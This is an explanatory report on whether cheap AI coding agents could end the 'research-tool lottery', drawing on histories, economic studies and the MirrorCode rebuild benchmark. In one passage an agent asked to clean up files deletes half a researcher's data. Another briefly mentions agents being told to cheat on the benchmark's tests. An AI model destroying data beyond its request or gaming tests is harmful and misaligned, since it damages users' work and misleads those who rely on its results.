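# Whether cheap AI-written tools end the research-tool lottery

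## What is the research-tool lottery?

The research-tool lottery is the tendency of a research idea to succeed because it suits the available tools rather than because it is better than its rivals. "Tools" covers programming languages, code libraries, datasets, benchmarks (the shared tests on which researchers compare their methods) and chips. Researchers usually take these from earlier work instead of making their own. An idea that fits them is quick to try, while one that fits badly may need months of building before anyone learns whether it is any good. AI agents can now write large programs for little money, so a researcher with these agents might build whatever an idea needs. Whether that would end the lottery depends on what the lottery consists of and how strong the evidence is that it exists.

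The term "research-tool lottery" broadens Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses that term for cases where an idea wins because it is "suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is superior. The paper has a separate section on software lotteries. For most of the time until the mid-1990s, Hooker writes, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that handle logical expressions well. Those languages suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. People who wanted to work on neural networks, which learn their own representations from data, found both languages cumbersome and mostly wrote in low-level ones such as C++. Matlab gave them a suitable language in 1992, but the supply of libraries improved only in the 2000s. Hooker doubts that anyone can separate the long popularity of symbolic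 AI from how easily it fitted the languages and machines of the day.

### Neural networks and the graphics processor

Hooker's most detailed example is the slow acceptance of deep neural networks, even though most of their parts existed early. Backpropagation, which calculates how to change each connection in a network to reduce the error, dates by her account from 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers first paired them with backpropagation in 1989. The field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

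Hooker attributes the delay "in large part" to hardware. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which involves many small sums that can run at the same time. The general-purpose processors (CPUs) of the period carried out instructions one after another and fetched data through a single channel from memory. That channel became a bottleneck, which made networks with many layers infeasible. Essays from the 1980s already called for massively parallel machines, and engineers built some, but most of them, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to logic programming. Later chips for neural networks failed because custom silicon was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

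The way out was the graphics processor (GPU), which had been used for video games and animation since the 1970s and happens to be very good at running simple operations in parallel. Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks in the 2000s, and scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as networks grew deeper. Hooker compares two papers from this period. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this history, because the task stayed the same while the machine changed.

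### Capsule networks

Her more recent case has not yet ended in success. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) built a new kind of network to address the difficulty convolutional networks have in recognising things from an unfamiliar viewpoint. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that can record properties of an object such as its position and orientation. The design assumes that each spot in the image holds at most one object of the capsule's type. Capsules for parts (a nose, a mouth) then pass their output to whichever capsule for a whole (a face) best agrees with their predictions. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton thought capsule research was about as far along as research on recurrent networks for speech recognition had been at the start of the century, when an older method still dominated that field.

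Capsules were slow because they use unusual operations. *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) reported that capsules ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and other accelerators, which nearly all machine-learning research uses. Much of the problem was in the software just above the chip. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning libraries, use kernels for heavy computation. Kernels are routines that engineers have tuned for one operation on one type of chip. Tuning is hard, so engineers have done it for only a small set of operations, which did not include the capsule's own.

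A researcher in this position could ask a compiler to generate a new kernel. When Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, a far easier target than a capsule, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour of automatic search. In another test, a compiler beat hand-tuned code after about 17 minutes, but that was for one kernel, and a whole model may need many. The researcher could instead rewrite the capsule operation as a series of operations that the libraries already supported. This was both the easiest and the fastest option, even though it meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the computation needed. Barham and Isard complained that their colleagues were doing excellent work speeding up five-year-old benchmarks but were gradually making new ideas harder to explore. In 2022 Renzulli and Grangetto, in *Towards Efficient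 Capsule Networks*, still described capsules as promising on toy datasets but too hard to scale up for more complex tasks.

### Datasets and benchmarks

The lottery extends to datasets and benchmarks. A method also needs data to learn from and a score to report, and a researcher whose idea calls for unusual data starts with neither. The best-known measurement of how few datasets and benchmarks the field relies on is now dated, since its figures stop at 2020. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) sorted 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use, into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis or face recognition.

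For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, dataset *i* has *xᵢ* uses, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

and a factor of n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. A value of 0 means that papers use all datasets equally, and 1 means that a single dataset gets every use. By 2020 the median task stood at 0.60. To get a feel for that number, imagine a task with four datasets and ten uses, seven of them on one dataset and one on each of the others: its corrected Gini is exactly 0.60. Allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though more slowly in language research. More than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in a related sample went to datasets from just twelve institutions.

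Many of these datasets were also used for purposes their makers hadn't intended. In the median task, researchers used a dataset from another task 57.8% of the time. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language research. Of the papers on generating images, 7.49% tested their methods on data collected for that purpose. Yet in the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use had been created by that task's own research community. They were just used less often than the borrowed ones. A shortage of new datasets therefore does not fully explain the borrowing, so a large supply of cheap new tools may not change what researchers do.

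Other counts broadly agree. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10% of language datasets had as many papers as all other language datasets combined, as did the top 5% of vision datasets in their field. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) found that the making of language models has spread out, with 95 organisations releasing their first model in 2023 alone, but that influence over benchmarks has not. Cebrian and colleagues scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, divided the score among the authors' institutions, and got a Gini of 0.89. They used a language model to guess those institutions, so the second decimal is unreliable. The 0.89 should be compared with the figure of over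 0.80 that Koch and colleagues found for institutions, not with their 0.60 for datasets within a task.

### Why old tools stay in use

Economists have a general account of such persistence, called path dependence. Its most famous illustration is Paul David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists trained on the common layout, and as more of them learned it, it made less sense for anyone to buy or learn another. In 1989 Brian Arthur generalised the argument to any technology with increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes it more attractive to the next.

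Research tools have several sources of increasing returns. Some are fixed costs: a new chip takes $30–80 million to develop by Hooker's figures, and pays only if its use lasts more than three years, so chip makers bet on ideas that have already won. Some come from learning, as with the generations of students who had to master LISP. Others grow with the number of users, because a score on a benchmark that everyone knows is easy to compare and easy to publish. The logic fits into one inequality. Suppose tool A is worth *a* to a researcher working alone and tool B is worth *b*, and every other user of a tool adds *r* to its value. The researcher picks A whenever

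a + r·n_A > b + r·n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users. Even someone whose idea B suits better will therefore choose A once its lead in users exceeds (b − a)/r. Chance can decide who gets the early lead, and after that the lead keeps itself up. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, on the SIGARCH blog for computer architects, describe the same deadlock in AI chips: nobody uses an alternative kind of hardware because nobody supports it, and nobody supports it because nobody uses it.

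### The case that popular tools are simply good

None of this proves that the losing tool or idea was better. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and the early competition among keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, the rival layout of 1936. They cite three ergonomic studies that found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, but did not consider this a clear win. The objection was still being made in 2025, when Galbraith and Kay, in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, counted QWERTY's supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article fixed in readers' minds.

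*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* sets a fairly demanding standard for proving a harmful lock-in. Everyone would have to come out ahead by switching together, even after accounting for the time and money the switch takes. This can fail when *r* in the inequality above is large, because sharing a slightly worse tool may then be the best outcome for nearly everyone. Koch and colleagues similarly concede that a field has to concentrate on a benchmark dataset for a while to find out whether it measures anything.

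The same objection, applied to research ideas, is that deep learning runs well on today's chips because it was good enough to justify building chips around it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the view that deep learning "won fair and square" because it improves so reliably with more computation, but they warn that such uniformity could also hide the lottery. The objection can also be made about capsule networks. In *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*, Gu (2021) identified the components that helped capsules cope with distorted images, put them into simple convolutional networks, and got better robustness than the capsules had. Perhaps capsules lost partly on merit. Barham and Isard showed that the idea was hard to try, not that it was right, and Hooker leaves open whether capsules are the future of computer vision.

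The neural-network case holds up better, because neural networks succeeded once they got suitable hardware. But that kind of proof exists only for ideas that eventually got the tools they needed. There is no record of how good the others would have been, and Hooker concedes that the counterfactual is hard to model. It seems safe to say that tools change how hard an idea is to test, but nobody knows how often this has kept a better idea from succeeding.

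### What it would mean to dissolve the lottery

In this report, an inherited tool is a library, dataset, benchmark or machine that a researcher takes over from earlier work, and a bespoke tool is one written for a single project or researcher. An off-path idea is one that inherited tools support badly, such as capsule networks in 2019. An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a team of them, that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction.

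The research-tool lottery would end if researchers' choice of ideas no longer depended on which tools exist. A researcher who had inherited a quite different set of tools would then still pursue the same ideas. Easier programming helps, but it ends the lottery only if every other obstacle to pursuing an idea that existing tools don't support, such as checking the new tool and measuring rival methods on it, also becomes too small to affect the choice.

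Even without the lottery, it would be fair to pass over an idea because it needs ten times as much computation as its rivals on any conceivable machine. The hundredfold copying in capsule networks was different, because it came from the lack of a suitable kernel, which is a piece of software that someone could write. Chips are much harder to replace. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, puts hardware development at two to three years, compared with weeks or months for a change in algorithms. For now, then, an automated researcher would have to choose among existing chips, even if it could write its own code for the less common ones.

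## How could cheap AI-written tools end it, and has a cheap tool done so before?

The argument that AI agents will end the research-tool lottery is short:

1. Off-path ideas lose mainly because building new tools for them is expensive.
2. AI agents make building cheap.
3. Researchers will therefore be free to choose among ideas on merit.

People who argue this way may be making a weak claim, that the lottery shrinks because researchers can afford to try some ideas that nobody could before, or a strong claim, that it disappears. The strong claim requires the other obstacles to become negligible too. The word "mainly" in the first premise supports only the weak claim, because removing the largest obstacle can leave the others in place.

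*The Bespoke Flywheel*, a short blog post about research and engineering, comes close to the strong claim. It predicts that the cost of niche, disposable software "will effectively hit zero". It argues that engineers used to build tools only for problems common enough to justify the effort, so researchers with an unusual problem had to accept a generic tool and an imprecise answer. This held research back a lot, because most problems at its frontier are unusual. Now a researcher can describe the problem to an agent, get a working tool in two minutes, use it for three hours and throw it away. Only the researcher's capacity to ask good questions and interpret the answers would still be scarce. But the post's examples are modest: a custom slice of data analysis, a dashboard for one kind of failure, and a nicer display for reading test samples. Such tools are built on existing software and are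 a long way from the tuned kernels that capsule networks lacked.

In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists make the weak claim, describing themselves as "far less limited by a lack of software engineering resources" than before. One of them, Messing, used an agent to turn a minimal implementation of a statistical method into a documented package for the programming language R in just over a day. They do not say that researchers will now pick their questions on merit, and one of their worries suggests otherwise.

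Willison (2026), who writes about programming, says skilled programmers could always reverse-engineer the devices in their homes, but it was rarely worth the effort, especially as an undocumented device may change and break the program. Agents reduce the effort needed to get such a program working, and the effort wasted if it fails. Maintenance is also less daunting when the owner can throw the code away and start again. Willison's example is household automation, but a researcher with an off-path idea faces the same risks, because the tool may never work and, if it does, nobody else will maintain it.

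### What an off-path idea costs

The off-path cost, *L*, is the extra cost of pursuing an off-path idea instead of one that the inherited tools support. It has five parts:

L = B + T + M + X + D

- *B* is the cost of building the tool.
- *T* is the cost of validating it, which means checking that it computes what it should.
- *M* is the cost of re-measuring baselines: running existing methods on the new tool, so that there is something to compare the new idea with.
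- *X* is the cost of converting data, models and results between the new tool and the ones everybody else uses.
- *D* is the cost of slower running, since new code has not had years of tuning.

If V stands for the expected value of an idea, with its chance of failure already included, a researcher pursues the off-path idea only when

V(off-path) − V(supported) > L

Both sides must be measured in the same unit. Researcher-days would work, if the value of a result is the number of days a researcher would be willing to work for it.

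Suppose, as an invented example, that building takes 60 researcher-days, validating 15, re-measuring baselines 10, and converting 5, and that slower running adds another 10. Then L is 100, and an off-path idea that is better than its rival by 90 days still loses. The table shows what happens as agents reduce the researcher time some of these jobs take.

| Researcher-days (invented) | Before agents | Building 20 times cheaper | Building free | B, T, M and X all 20 times cheaper |
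|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building (B) | 60 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Validating (T) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Re-measuring baselines (M) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Converting (X) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slower running (D) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Off-path cost (L)** | **100** | **43** | **40** | **14.5** |

Cutting build time by a factor of 20 reduces L from 100 days to 43, a factor of 2.3. Cutting it to zero saves only three more days.

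This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s as a limit on parallel computers. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 20 this gives 2.3, and it stays below 2.5 however large s gets. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience, similarly argues that making isolated parts of a software company's work ten times faster doesn't make the company ten times faster, because review, testing, legal requirements and product decisions have to keep up. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, expect something similar in research, where the remaining bottlenecks may slow progress even after AI has fully automated many steps.

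A fall in L from 100 to 43 could still matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the off-path ideas that are better than their supported rivals are better by 50 researcher-days on average, and that these advantages follow an exponential distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare. The share of these ideas worth pursuing is then e^(−L/50), which is 14% when L is 100 and 42% when L is 43, so faster building alone would triple the number of good off-path ideas that somebody tries. If building took no time, the share would be 45%, and more than half of the better ideas would still lose to worse ones. On these numbers the weak claim is true and important, but the strong claim is false.

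### Whether the other costs fall too

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that validating, re-measuring and converting are also largely programming, so agents should reduce the work they take too. The Brookings group expects researchers to use agents to check their own analyses, run robustness checks they would once have skipped, and replicate other people's work. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* includes an optimistic scenario in which a fleet of agents can rewrite almost any software overnight, which would make conversion a minor task. The last column of the table assumes that agents cut the first four costs twentyfold. L then falls to 14.5, and about 75% of the better off-path ideas become worth pursuing. Most of the remaining cost comes from slower running, which agents could reduce by tuning the code but could not eliminate where the chip is the problem.

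How much agents reduce each of these burdens has to be measured, and validation looks the hardest to reduce. An agent that misunderstood the idea while writing the tool may misunderstand it again while writing the tests. It can also make mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Messing once asked an agent to clean up some code and data files and found that it had deleted half of the data, which he eventually recovered.

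In one respect the formula understates the benefit of building tools quickly, because it counts the full L for every idea. In practice a researcher builds the tool, looks at the results, and drops ideas that seem hopeless before starting on baselines or conversion. Suppose three ideas in four are dropped at this stage. In the invented example, the average attempt then took 60 + 40/4 = 70 days before agents and takes 3 + 40/4 = 13 days with them, a reduction by a factor of more than five. This is the research version of Willison's point about how much is lost when an attempt fails. The saving depends, however, on being able to tell a bad idea from a faulty tool at a glance, which takes at least some validation.

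In another respect the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that a researcher's day is worth the same with agents as without them. Agents speed up work on supported ideas too. Suppose that without agents a supported project takes 50 days and an off-path one takes 150. If agents cut the supported project to 10 days and L to 43, the off-path project takes 53 days. That is much faster than before, but the researcher now gives up five supported projects to do it instead of three. Someone whose career depends on the number of papers they publish could reasonably respond to faster coding by staying closer to the inherited tools than before.

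The Brookings piece raises this kind of worry. Agents make it much faster to produce research from datasets that already exist or are easy to collect, so researchers may only ask questions that suit such data. In the extreme case, hundreds of researchers would set their agents to work on a single dataset, and together they would be likely to mistake some of its noise for a finding. The piece also mentions research that found both higher productivity and a narrower focus with earlier forms of AI.

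We can't decide between these possibilities by arithmetic alone. But research tools have suddenly become cheap before, and economists have studied several of these cases as natural experiments, which are events that changed conditions for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to their work. If the cost of tools had been keeping researchers away from certain ideas, they should have moved towards those ideas once the cost fell.

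### The Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a camera that let people control Xbox games by moving their bodies. It cost $150 and captured movement in three dimensions. A company that makes electronics kits offered $1,000, then $2,000, for free software that would connect the Kinect to other machines, and a Spanish student won the money within a week of the launch. Microsoft talked about working with law enforcement to keep the device tamper-resistant, but then gave up and let people adapt it.

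Before the Kinect, researchers on motion sensing used ordinary cameras, or three-dimensional ones that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and gave coarse pictures. Either way, they had to write their own software to clean up the images, trace movements and fill in missing parts, and they had to adapt most of it to their own laboratory. The Kinect did much of this by itself, so it reduced the programming work as well as the cost of equipment. That makes it a better precedent for coding agents than one might expect a camera to be.

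Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the publication database of the IEEE, the main professional body in electrical engineering, to track 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before the Kinect appeared and 9,590 who first did so afterward. They matched both groups with researchers who never worked on motion sensing but had similar records of publications, co-authors and range of subjects. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each group from 2007–2010 to 2011–2014 with the change in its matched group, to remove trends common to both.

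After the Kinect, the insiders published 9% more papers than their matched group, and the newcomers published 65% more than theirs. The newcomers went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while the researchers matched with them fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Furman and Teodoridis also used an algorithm to sort all the papers of each year by their wording into topics, about 50 in total. The newcomers covered 43% more distinct topics a year, or roughly one extra topic each, while the insiders covered 5% more. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves went on to detect seizures in infants from a combination of sound and video.

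These figures probably overstate the effect on newcomers. Furman and Teodoridis define newcomers as people who took up motion sensing after 2010, so the group leaves out everyone the Kinect did not draw into the field. Newcomers' publications on other subjects still rose by 36%, so the new topic doesn't account for the whole gain. But people who enter a new field may simply be in an energetic phase of their careers, and matching on past output can't fully rule that out. The figures for insiders, which don't have this problem, are much smaller.

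Another sign of movement comes from comparing each year's new authors rather than following the same people over time. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, the share with a paper on motion sensing that year rose from 0.99% in 2010 to 2.50% in 2014.

Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, had earlier studied how the Kinect affected who works with whom. She found that the fall in cost partly replaced the specialists a team would otherwise have needed, and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. In terms of the off-path cost, the expertise needed to build a motion-sensing system had been part of B, and for outsiders it was probably a larger part than the price of the camera. Furman and Teodoridis think so too, though they say they cannot separate the saving in money from the saving in skill.

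The Kinect improved the tools available to researchers, but their choice of ideas still depended on tools. It drew people towards ideas that suited a cheap indoor depth camera. A researcher in 2012 might have chosen motion sensing, for example, because the Kinect was available. The device worked badly in bright sunlight, so ideas that needed outdoor measurements gained much less from it.

### Engineered mice

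Genetically engineered mice are also research tools. Laboratories use strains with a particular altered gene to study a disease or a biological process. In the 1990s, the obstacle to using some of these mice was legal. The US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with the chemical company DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that removed an intellectual-property barrier for academics, according to the American Economic Association.

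The agreements covered some engineered mice and not others. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked mice to the papers that first described them and compared later research on the two groups before and after the change. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to work in more varied directions. In the working-paper version, Murray and colleagues attribute the growth in follow-on research to a substantial rise in this more varied work. Easier access to existing mice did not lead laboratories to create fewer new ones.

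This design is cleaner than the Kinect study's in one way, because the agreements determined which mice belonged to which group, while the Kinect's newcomers selected themselves. But it is a weaker precedent for AI-written tools, because the mice already existed and nobody had to build anything. The study supports the first premise's general idea that obstacles around tools narrow the range of research, but it cannot show how much of the narrowing comes from the cost of building them.

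### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

The most recent case involves AI, and economists disagree about part of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and costs $100,000 or more. By 2021 researchers had done this for around 130,000 of the hundreds of millions of proteins whose sequences they knew. In July of that year Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of structures for free, which its program AlphaFold2 had predicted from the proteins' sequences. By 2022 there were over 200 million.

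Until then, a biologist interested in a protein without a known structure had been in much the same position as a researcher with an off-path idea. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* gives the example of scientists studying reproduction in zebrafish, who had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise for the structural work. Hill and Stein tested whether free structures drew researchers towards such proteins. For 546,646 proteins from a curated database, they counted the papers on each from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that only reported a structure. The comparison group was the roughly 8% of proteins in the database that already had an experimental structure in 2021, since researchers learned little new about them from AlphaFold.

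The solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates rather than totals. After AlphaFold, research on previously unsolved proteins grew by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers on several proteins. By 2024 the difference had reached 35–40%. The effect is smaller, at 7–17%, if proteins moderately similar to one with a known structure also count as solved. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less plausible that an unrelated event around 2021 caused the shift.

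Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures. They counted laboratory tests of whether a candidate molecule binds to a given protein, but their estimates are imprecise and cover only three years. They suggest that a structure is not enough to start looking for a drug, because a company first wants to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. They also cite estimates that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets but that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They attribute the continued attention to long-familiar proteins to path dependence. AlphaFold made one expensive input free, and the bottleneck in drug research moved to the next one, much as it does in the table when building becomes free and L stays at 40.

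The disagreement concerns structural biologists, who determine structures by experiment. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and compared well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins before and after its release. For a protein predicted with high confidence along its full length, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. Those that appeared were more often close relatives of solved proteins, and entirely new folds became rarer. Mohnen and Gans point out that these experiments supply the training data for the next prediction systems, so the effect may reinforce itself.

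Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same public archive of structures. The share of novel targets in structural biologists' projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2. By late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points higher than the old trend would have predicted. Among researchers who use the structures, the share of papers on understudied human genes also stopped declining, and Sun and colleagues estimate a gain of 29% relative to the 2020 level.

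The results differ partly because the teams make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the present with a continued decline, so they count a steady share as a gain, and the size of that gain depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones in the same years. These choices don't fully explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues find the recovery mostly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures. All three studies are recent preprints or working papers. The evidence is firmer for people who use structures than for people who produce them, because Sun and colleagues, like Hill and Stein, find that users turned towards neglected proteins.

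Sun and colleagues also offer a simple model of when a tool widens research and when it narrows it. Let *z* be the distance of a project from what is already known, and h(z) the researcher's estimate of its chance of success. The tool's contribution is the ratio of that chance with the tool to the chance without it:

r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z)

If r rises with distance, the tool helps most where little is known and draws researchers there. They call such a tool frontier-expanding and consider AlphaFold2 an example. If r falls with distance, the tool is data-reinforcing. Their example is molecular replacement, which uses a known, similar structure to help work out a new one from experimental data. It is very useful near proteins that researchers have already solved but adds little far from them, so it makes familiar areas even more attractive.

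A coding agent that writes unusual software as easily as ordinary software helps off-path ideas most, since they need the most new software. An agent that works quickly with popular libraries but poorly elsewhere could put those ideas further behind, even if it shortened every project. This happened in the invented case above, where the off-path project went from taking three times as long as its rival to taking five times as long.

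A free tool also does not reach everyone equally. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research. The tool was free for both groups, so something other than price must explain the difference, perhaps skill or the resources to follow up a prediction.

### Shared tools and bespoke ones

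These cases offer decent support for the weak form of the first premise. Researchers respond when a tool becomes cheap, and outsiders to a field seem to respond more than insiders. But the Kinect, the mice and AlphaFold2 were all shared tools. Each reached many researchers in the same form, which limited several burdens that the only user of a bespoke tool has to bear alone.

Validation is the clearest example, because one careful check of a tool serves all its users. Independent scientists assessed AlphaFold2's predictions against experimental structures before most biologists used it, and the program attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction. Hill and Stein report that a team of specialists later compared around 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids in the most confident category were meaningfully out of place. Comparison was also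 easier, because two laboratories with a Kinect had the same device and could connect it to their computers with the same free software.

The invented figures show how much sharing matters. If *N* researchers use the same tool and split the work of building and validating it, each of them bears

(B + T) / N

At the old building time of 60 days, plus 15 days of validation, a tool shared by 100 users takes 0.75 days of work per user. A bespoke tool that an agent builds in the equivalent of 3 days still needs 15 days of validation, and its single user bears all 18. The shared tool therefore takes far less work per user, even though it took twenty times as long to build. But an off-path idea seldom has a hundred people ready to share its tool, at least until somebody has shown that the idea works.

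## Can AI agents build research software from scratch, and for which machines?

In the invented example, agents make building a tool twenty times cheaper. The closest thing to a measurement of the real figure is Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark released in June 2026 in which an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, which studies how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Some are software that a research group would normally inherit.

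### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program. It can run the copy with any command but can't read its code. As Epoch AI explains, the agent has no internet access and can't use other people's libraries, so it has to design and write the whole program itself. The tests check whether the new program's output exactly matches the original's. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them. An attempt counts as a solution only if it passes them all.

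These rules also make cheating difficult. The agent's version is scored on a separate system that lacks the original program, so it can't call that program, and a version that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or 32 to 271 times as much. A twentyfold speedup is a reasonable guess for programs like gotree, though the engineer's time is only an estimate.

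The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a little-used command for date annotations. Under the benchmark's rules that is a failure, though most biologists would never notice the bug.

According to the benchmark's paper, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 466*, at least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs. For four more, at least one run passed over 99% of the tests, and for the remaining four, no run did. Claude Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

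At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All three reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none solved any of the largest. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The paper still says that models successfully rebuilt large programs, probably because it counts near-perfect runs as successes. Models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Stronger models have appeared since June, so the 56% figure is already out of date.

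Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard is a harder test than the one in the paper, so scores from the two can't be compared directly. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). One run on a large program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, so it would have exceeded the leaderboard's time limit.

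Newer models are not always cheaper, either. GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Still, $2,600 is little to pay for software that would take a person months to build.

### How far MirrorCode resembles research

The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some where there were signs. It concludes that memory doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. Any such contribution matters more for the research-tool lottery than for most uses of the benchmark, because a new idea needs software that nobody has written yet, and agents couldn't rely on memory of the original code to build it.

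A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the benchmark, made a different objection. The reader argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can write them one small piece at a time. Clark, by contrast, is struck that an agent can explore an unfamiliar program from the outside and work out how to build its own. Both have a point. The small programs raise the average score, but a programming language such as pkl is hard to dismiss as a collection of separate functions.

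The larger difference from research is that a MirrorCode agent can always find out what the finished program should do, by running the original if the documentation is unclear. A researcher with an off-path idea often has only a rough description of the tool, and may change that description after seeing the first results. So the benchmark measures the cost of building (*B* in the formula for the off-path cost) in the most favourable case, where somebody has already decided everything the program should do.

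Most of the software that an unusual idea needs is ordinary. Somebody who wants to try a new kind of tree in evolutionary biology still has to read the usual files, draw diagrams and calculate distances. If an agent can rebuild all of this in a day, the researcher can change a basic assumption in the program instead of working around it. That was seldom practical with a 16,000-line toolkit written by someone else.

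### Common and rare programming languages

A shortage of suitable languages can hold back an idea, as Hooker showed in her history of LISP and Prolog. Agents could make this worse if they write well only in the languages they saw most often in training. Public code collections contain far more Python than Fortran or Julia, two languages many scientists use.

MirrorCode can be used to test this because agents have to rebuild the same program in different languages. The leaderboard generally uses Go, which is popular, and Ada, which is much rarer, while the paper used six languages in all. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several of the six, for $100 to $400. That range covers both models as well as the languages, so changing the language made at most a fourfold difference to the price for this program. An increase from $100 to $400 would deter few laboratories.

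Other tests show a much larger gap between strong and weak agents. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post, reports results for six coding agents on problems in four deliberately odd programming languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a tape of 30,000 cells and change the numbers on it. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32.5% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. According to the post, no mainstream benchmark shows nearly as large a gap between the same models.

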